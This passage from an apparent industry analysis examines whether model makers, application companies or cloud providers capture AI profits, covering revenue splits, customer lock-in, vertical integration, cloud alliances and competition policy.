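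An established software company can survive such losses longer than a start-up because its subscriptions still bring in 2,700 dollars of profit a month. But it also has more to lose if the AI works well. When an agent lets eighty people do the work of a hundred, a customer needs twenty fewer subscriptions, and the company loses 540 dollars of profit each month. A start-up can charge for the work done without losing existing subscriptions. A supplier such as Salesforce, whose software holds its customers' sales records, has a stronger position than the maker of a code editor, because any company's agent needs those records. Salesforce can charge for access to them or keep rival agents out, though customers may object that the records are theirs.

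### Reading figures on business spending

Figures on what businesses spend on AI can make application companies look more profitable than they are. When a business pays 100 dollars to an application company with a gross margin of −20 percent, a survey of buyers counts the full 100 dollars as spending on applications and none as spending on models or data centres. But the application company pays its suppliers 120 dollars, and its investors cover the 20-dollar loss. That money in effect subsidises the customers, who receive tokens worth more than they paid.

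Ramp's data record real payments, which makes them more reliable than a questionnaire, but the businesses that use Ramp may not be typical. The data can show whether a company pays Anthropic directly or pays an application company instead, but not how much of the payment to the application company then goes to Anthropic. Bornstein and colleagues do estimate where application companies' money goes next, though their firm invests in AI companies.

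## Model companies that own the application or the data centre

A payment made directly to Anthropic is just as hard to assign to a layer. It may buy tokens for a customer's own software or a subscription to Claude Code, which is an application that includes a harness. The argument for applications and data centres is based on separate companies bargaining with each other, but many of the large companies work in several layers.

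| Company | Chips and data centres | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own chips and owns data centres | Gemini | Search, Workspace, the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Buys most of its chips and owns data centres | OpenAI's, Anthropic's and some of its own | Microsoft 365, GitHub |
| SpaceX | Buys most of its chips and owns data centres | Grok | Cursor, Twitter |
| OpenAI | Rents most of its machines | GPT | ChatGPT, Codex |
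| Anthropic | Rents most of its machines | Claude | Claude, Claude Code |

Premise 4a could therefore be right that the application earns the profit and still mislead investors, if the model companies own the best applications.

### Does the model or the application earn the money?

Suppose a model company sells its own coding agent for 20 dollars a month. A subscriber uses tokens that would cost an outside developer 15 dollars and that cost the company 4.50 to supply. If its accountants charge the application 15 dollars for the tokens, the application earns 5 dollars and the model earns 10.50. If they charge it 4.50, the application earns 15.50 and the model earns nothing. The company earns 15.50 either way, so its accounts can't show which layer earned the money.

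It is more useful to ask what the company would lose without each part. One test keeps the application but replaces the model with the best one that a rival sells. The other keeps the model but runs it in someone else's harness. Suppose a customer values the four combinations like this:

| Combination | Value to the customer per month |
|---|---|
| The company's model in its own harness | 100 dollars |
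| The company's model in an open-source harness | 85 dollars |
| A rival's model in the company's harness | 40 dollars |
| A rival's model in an open-source harness | 35 dollars |

The company's product is worth 65 dollars more than the last combination, which the customer can get without the company. Replacing the model lowers the value by 60 dollars, and replacing the harness lowers it by 15. These losses add up to 75 dollars rather than 65 because the harness adds more to the better model than to the worse one. There is no single correct way to split the 65 dollars. The model accounts for 50 to 60 dollars and the harness for 5 to 15, depending on which is added first.

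Judging by coding experiments, Anthropic is close to this example. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did far better on the hardest problems than any other company's model, whichever harness ran it.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 was a rougher test of whether real customers follow the model. They still had Claude Code, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become worse relative to rivals' in practical use. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Price cuts explain little of that, because adding back the 600 million dollars they cost would raise growth only to about 52 percent. Mowshowitz also mentions a possible summer lull and customers' worries about how long Anthropic keeps the data they send to Fable. Any company would also find it hard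 to keep growing by 144 percent a quarter. The slowdown fits the view that customers follow the model but doesn't prove it.

OpenAI's recovery that summer is harder to interpret because the company released models and applications together. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, credited the recovery to the GPT-5.6 models, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks.

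Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Spellbook evidently believed its customers would accept a different model. If it was right, the application mattered more than the model in at least one kind of legal work, where benchmarks are a poor guide to quality.

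PitchBook argued in June that Anthropic's lasting advantage was Claude Code, which had 54 percent of the business market for coding tools, rather than its benchmark scores. But that share may partly reflect the quality of the model, since people may choose Claude Code to get Claude. Anthropic also makes it expensive to use Claude through other companies' tools. It announced that from June 2026 subscriptions would cover chats and Claude Code sessions in a terminal, while third-party agent tools would draw on a separate allowance at full list prices. A heavy user who switched to one of those tools could lose a discount that matters far more to them than a few points on a benchmark.

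In coding, then, customers seem to pay mainly for the model, but the harness matters because it determines who collects their money and on what terms.

### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue splits

Neither company publishes how its revenue divides between its own products and access sold to developers, which would be the most useful split. Anthropic divides its revenue by billing method. According to Sacra, usage charges brought in 26.3 billion dollars, or 79 percent, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in 6.9 billion, or 21 percent.

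The 79 percent includes a lot of revenue from Claude Code. Anthropic's standard plan for large companies starts at 20 dollars a month per person and charges for use at the same rates that developers pay. If a company's 1,000 programmers each use 200 dollars' worth of tokens a month in Claude Code, it pays 220,000 dollars. Anthropic would count 200,000 of that as charges for use, though all of it pays for Anthropic's own application. So the share for its own products is at least 21 percent and could be much higher.

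In February, Claude Code's annualised revenue was 2.5 billion dollars, about 18 percent of Anthropic's 14 billion. Narayanan and Kapur note that developer access still dominated Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, but they doubt that this will last.

OpenAI divides its revenue by type of customer. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that businesses provided more than half of it in the third quarter, earlier than the company had forecast. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported at the end of September that business sales had more than doubled since July. But businesses buy ChatGPT and Codex as well as access to the models, so these figures do not separate application revenue from model revenue. In January, developer access added about 1 billion dollars of annualised revenue in one month, roughly 5 percent of the company's total, but according to The Decoder,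 OpenAI did not disclose developer access's overall share.

In February 2026 OpenAI had about 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, and in March its revenue was running at 24 billion dollars a year. If each of them paid 20 dollars a month, together they provided roughly 14.2 billion dollars a year, or 59 percent of revenue. In one illustration of a future market, Peterson has the average consumer paying 12 dollars a month, because many choose cheaper plans. If consumers paid that and business users still paid 20 dollars, the share would be 39 percent. Narayanan and Kapur say that ChatGPT has long provided most of OpenAI's revenue, which fits the higher estimate better.

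Advertising is the one kind of income that clearly belongs to the application. Advertisers pay to reach ChatGPT's users and would probably pay as much if another company's model wrote the answers. OpenAI's advertising run rate was 3 billion dollars in December, about 6 percent of the annualised revenue it reported in October. SentiSense's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads reach a $1 billion run rate* gives OpenAI's 2026 advertising revenue target as 2.5 billion dollars. The run rate was only 2 billion just before the holidays, so OpenAI will probably miss the target.

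### Why model companies are moving towards the customer

Narayanan and Kapur expect model companies to escape thin margins on tokens by selling more than tokens. They compare AI with business software, which has kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. They say those margins are high because another copy of a program costs almost nothing, customers find it hard to leave, and a program stays useful long enough to repay the cost of writing it.

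AI products lack two of the advantages that make software profitable, because every answer takes machine time and a model loses its lead within months. Model companies' hopes of software-like profits therefore depend mostly on making it hard for customers to leave.

Narayanan and Kapur describe a ladder of things a model company can sell. At the bottom are tokens, followed by products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, then AI that works inside a company's own records. At the top are "digital workers", agents that a company treats as staff. A customer might pay for digital workers out of its wage budget, which is far larger than its software budget. What the customer is buying matters more than how it is billed, so a model company could sell a digital worker and still charge by the token.

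IBM set an encouraging precedent for model companies by moving into services as computers became a commodity, and it eventually sold its personal computer division to Lenovo. Telephone companies also tried hard to sell more than a connection, but most of the profit went to the companies whose services ran over their lines.

A model company could also profit by getting so far ahead that it has no real competitors. Narayanan and Kapur consider this highly implausible, but Anthropic may not. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Applications may therefore be only a fallback plan for at least one of these companies.

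### Five ways to keep customers

Narayanan and Kapur list five ways in which a model company could hold on to its customers and charge them more.

A model company can embed itself in a customer's work. An agent accumulates memories, documents, instructions and tests that belong to one customer, and these are hard to move even if the underlying model is easy to replace. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is perhaps the first product from a major model company designed to work like a colleague. Narayanan and Kapur warn that if it joined every team, it could become an employee that the customer cannot fire.

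Evidence that AI is useful to companies is easier to find than evidence that they are stuck with one supplier. The consulting firm PwC, which uses Claude itself and builds it into work for clients, reported cutting an insurance process from ten weeks to ten days, but another model might have done as well. Sacra also puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total, though they may still be free to switch.

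Embedding has two weaknesses. Companies keep most of their important records in systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, which the model companies don't control. Anthropic has also published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools and data. The protocol helps Claude get into companies, but it also makes Claude easier to replace because a rival's model can use the same connections.

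An ecosystem keeps customers because other people's additions make the product more useful, as outside programs did for Windows. OpenAI tried to create a similar market with its GPT Store, where people could share customised versions of ChatGPT, but Narayanan and Kapur call it unsuccessful. They think the market for Claude plug-ins is too small to stop customers from leaving.

A stronger version would use customers' data to train better models, which would then attract more customers. Musk's claim that Cursor's data improved Grok is some evidence that this works for coding. Most businesses don't want a supplier to learn from their private data, and Spellbook's experience suggests that the supplier may also become a competitor. But Narayanan and Kapur point out that a model company could start the process by paying a single customer in each industry enough to share its data.

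Contracts are a more familiar method, with discounts for customers who commit to a minimum spend or sign for several years. So far they cover very little of Anthropic's business. Its 13.8 billion dollars of contracted future revenue equals about ten weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's long commitments to its suppliers with customers who can leave at any time. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* recommends that buyers resist long-term contracts.

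Bundling gives model companies that own widely used software an advantage. Microsoft includes Copilot in Microsoft 365, and Google includes Gemini in Workspace, so the AI seems free to a company that already pays for the software. Salespeople can add it to a renewal instead of asking the customer for a new budget. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable package of older software to put their models into. But bundling doesn't guarantee success. Cursor grew quickly even though Microsoft was already selling GitHub Copilot to programmers.

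Habit can also keep customers. People who use one assistant every day learn its quirks and may lose the skill of working without it. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November, up from 1 billion two months earlier. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*, Friar describes use moving "from novelty to habit" and becoming more persistent. But a habit is worth little if people won't pay for it, and the 50 million consumer subscribers in February were only about a twentieth of the weekly users in August.

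Some users become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the application, some users campaigned under the slogan #Keep4o until the company brought the model back. But their attachment didn't obviously help OpenAI, which had to keep serving a model it wanted to retire.

Narayanan and Kapur add that buyers often can't judge the quality of writing or advice even after they receive it. Economists call such products credence goods. People choose lawyers and consultants more by reputation than by price. The same could happen with AI, but the idea fits current revenue badly because most of the business spending that Ramp could classify still goes to programming, where customers can run tests. It may fit future revenue better.

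A company could also charge for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint its agent resolves. Suppose a complaint costs 6 dollars to handle by hand and an agent resolves it with 20 cents of computing. A fee of 1 dollar would leave a gross margin of 80 percent and save the buyer 5 dollars.

Agreeing on what counts as a result is difficult. A customer can put three problems into one complaint, and the supplier can close complaints without solving them. Competition is just as serious a problem. A rival with an equally good agent could charge 90 cents, and the fee would then fall towards 20 cents like any other price. Narayanan and Kapur treat outcome pricing as a way to earn more from customers the company has already locked in by other means.

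Neither company has published an important contract of this kind. Anthropic has moved slightly away from selling only tokens by charging 8 cents for each hour that one of its hosted agents is active, but the customer pays this whether or not the agent succeeds.

### Services, royalties and ownership stakes

Peterson searched public documents for other ways model companies could earn more than the price of their tokens. Many involve sending people to work with customers. Forward-deployed engineers help a customer install AI and redesign its work, and Anthropic has committed 100 million dollars to train 10,000 of them by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 dollars per engineer for training, but at a salary of 250,000 dollars a year, whoever employs them will pay 2.5 billion dollars annually.

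OpenAI created the OpenAI Deployment Company for this work in May 2026, as a separate business in which it owns a majority. Peterson cites Axios reports that outside investors will receive a return of at least 17.5 percent, with a cap on profits, and that OpenAI guarantees their exit after five years. If those reports are right, OpenAI has taken on much of the risk.

Services on the present scale would add little to the companies' value. The consulting firm Accenture produced 10.9 billion dollars of free cash in its 2025 financial year, only about 3 percent of what either OpenAI or Anthropic would need each year in Peterson's more demanding calculation. Services can bring a model company a larger share of what customers spend, but at lower margins, because people cost more than tokens. Their main value may be that a customer whose work OpenAI's engineers have redesigned is more likely to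 keep buying OpenAI's tokens.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns service businesses. If AI makes those businesses more profitable, OpenAI can gain through dividends or by selling its shares. OpenAI owns only part of Thrive Holdings, so it would be wrong to count all of that company's revenue as OpenAI's.

Model companies could earn royalties from scientific discoveries. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments in protein production, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo carried them out in an automated laboratory. The two companies reported cutting the cost of producing one protein by 40 percent, and Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. Neither company has published whether OpenAI receives a share. Anthropic has bought the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio. Owning it could let Anthropic keep more of the profit from a discovery, but Anthropic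 would also have to pay for testing and selling the result.

An invented example shows why a royalty isn't obviously better than a token fee. Suppose a drug company spends 5 million dollars on tokens to find a new drug, and the model company keeps 3.5 million of it after machine costs. The model company could give up that profit in exchange for a 3 percent royalty on the drug, which would sell for 1 billion dollars a year if it succeeded. The royalty would bring in 30 million a year for ten years, but only after ten years of development, and only one project in twenty succeeds. If the model company requires a return of 10 percent a year, the royalty is worth about 3.6 million dollars today, almost the same as the token profit. At 15 percent, it is worth only 1.9 million.

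The customer may also stop needing the model company. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, stopped relying on OpenAI because it needed models designed for its own machines. Peterson concludes that buying a model works best when the customer can use it through a clearly defined interface, as Ginkgo did. A company whose product depends on continual changes to the model has good reason to build its own, and then it keeps the profit.

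### Owning the chips and data centres

Google is the most complete example of vertical integration. It trains and runs Gemini on its own chips (TPUs) in its own data centres, and can put the model into Search, Workspace, Android and Chrome. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026.

An integrated company can afford lower prices than an independent one. In the example at the start of this report, the customer paid 20 dollars a month, the application paid 8 of that for the model, and the whole chain spent 1 dollar on electricity and staff to serve the customer. If competition pushed the price down to 12 dollars, an extra customer would add 4 dollars to an independent application's gross profit and 11 dollars to that of a company that owned all three layers. The integrated company still has to pay for its chips and research, but it has much more reason to compete for each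 customer.

Google also earns money when customers choose Claude, Anthropic's model, over its own. Anthropic rents Google's cloud and chips and sells Claude alongside Gemini in Google's online store, and Google owns part of Anthropic. A customer who switches from Gemini to Claude may still be profitable for Google, and this hedge could be worth more to Google than having the best model.

SpaceX owns almost as many layers, but so far it relies mainly on the lowest, its data centres. At its full monthly rate, Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's computing capacity would equal about half of the AI division's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX also has Grok and Cursor, but supplying computing capacity to a competitor may be a larger business than either.

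The independent model companies are moving towards hardware more cautiously. Around the time of Anthropic's first filing, TokenFeed reported that the company had chosen not to build data centres, to avoid owning more computing capacity than it could use. Deutscher reported that by November Anthropic had committed some money to its own data centres. It also has 15 people designing a custom chip, according to Sacra, citing The Information.

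Buying chips would have paid well for a model company in 2026. In the earlier example of a single rented chip, the owner earned 26 percent a year at October's rents, and a model company that owned the chip would have kept that money. It would also have avoided some of the expensive short-term rentals that cut Anthropic's margin in the third quarter. But the return falls to zero at a rent of 1.70 dollars an hour, so a model company that owns chips depends on the shortage lasting, just as a neocloud does.

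### Alliances between clouds and model companies

Kshirsagar, the Princeton researcher who attributes the low profits of railways largely to regulation, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapur about the source of the lock-in. He thinks it will come from alliances between cloud companies and model companies, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. A business that keeps its data with Amazon can buy Claude through the same account, under the same contract and security approvals. The cloud company also gains whenever the model company grows.

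Through these alliances, cloud marketplaces handled 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and kept about 16 percent of those sales in fees, or about 16 dollars on a 100 dollar sale. If the cloud company also supplied all of the compute, at the third quarter's ratio of 58 cents per dollar of revenue, it would take in another 58 dollars. It would have to pay for the machines out of the total of about 74 dollars.

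Amazon has gained even more from its shares in Anthropic. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes an Amazon filing in which the company raised the value of its stake by about 50.5 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026. That is more than AWS's revenue in a recent quarter, but the gain brought in no cash.

But none of the alliances is exclusive. Anthropic sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft and rents machines from all three. It owes them at least 269 billion dollars, according to Rijo. Under an agreement revised in April 2026, Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. A customer who buys Claude through Amazon can also try another model there without moving its data. The alliance therefore ties the customer more firmly to Amazon than to Anthropic, and if Kshirsagar is right, much of the profit from lock-in may go to the cloud companies. That would support premise 4b for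 a reason unrelated to a shortage of chips.

According to Narayanan and Kapur, Nathan Lambert expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" and the market to split into two tiers. People whose work is at the frontier of knowledge would pay high prices for products built on the leading companies' best models, and everyone else would use open models. He predicts that the leading companies will let their sales to developers decline to protect these more profitable products.

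Some recent evidence fits this forecast. Anthropic entered Spellbook's market, OpenAI refused to supply Astra to Cursor, and OpenRouter's users buy most of their tokens from open-weight models. But OpenAI also cut Luna's price by 80 percent, which would be odd if it wanted to stop selling model access to developers, and Anthropic would lose a large part of its revenue if it let developer access decline now. Lambert's first prediction, of two tiers of customers, already describes marketplace prices fairly well, but there is much less evidence for his second.

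### Competition policy

Narayanan and Kapur expect that if the model companies lock in their customers, every business that depends on AI will face higher costs and a few companies will gain an advantage that is hard to reverse. Application companies face a more immediate problem, since their supplier can enter their market, as Anthropic did with legal software, or stop supplying them, as OpenAI did with Cursor. A model company can also sell its own application for less than rivals pay for the tokens alone.

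Cen and colleagues also warn that if many companies depend on one supplier, a failure there can spread to all of them. They add that circular financing, which can inflate market values, may be a sign of market concentration and anti-competitive behaviour.

Regulators have looked mostly at deals between model developers and cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that such deals could make it harder for model developers to change cloud supplier and for other companies to get computing power. By March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had decided that neither Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI nor Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic qualified for investigation under its merger rules.

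Merger rules fit these alliances poorly because the rules depend on a change of control, while the alliances work mainly through contracts. Anthropic's strategic business partners hold most of a class of non-voting shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so a cloud company can be Anthropic's investor, supplier and reseller at once without controlling it.

Narayanan and Kapur argue that both authorities have concentrated on the bottom layers and should look at the applications too. They want standards that let products work together, rules that let customers take their data elsewhere, and clear information about the cost of leaving, all in place before lock-in forms. Xu and colleagues' theory gives some support to the rules on moving data, since the openness trap can disappear when customers can take their experience with them. A rule for AI agents might let a business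 export its agent's memory, instructions and skills. Exports from a digital worker would be the hardest to use, because notes that one model wrote for itself may be much less useful to another.
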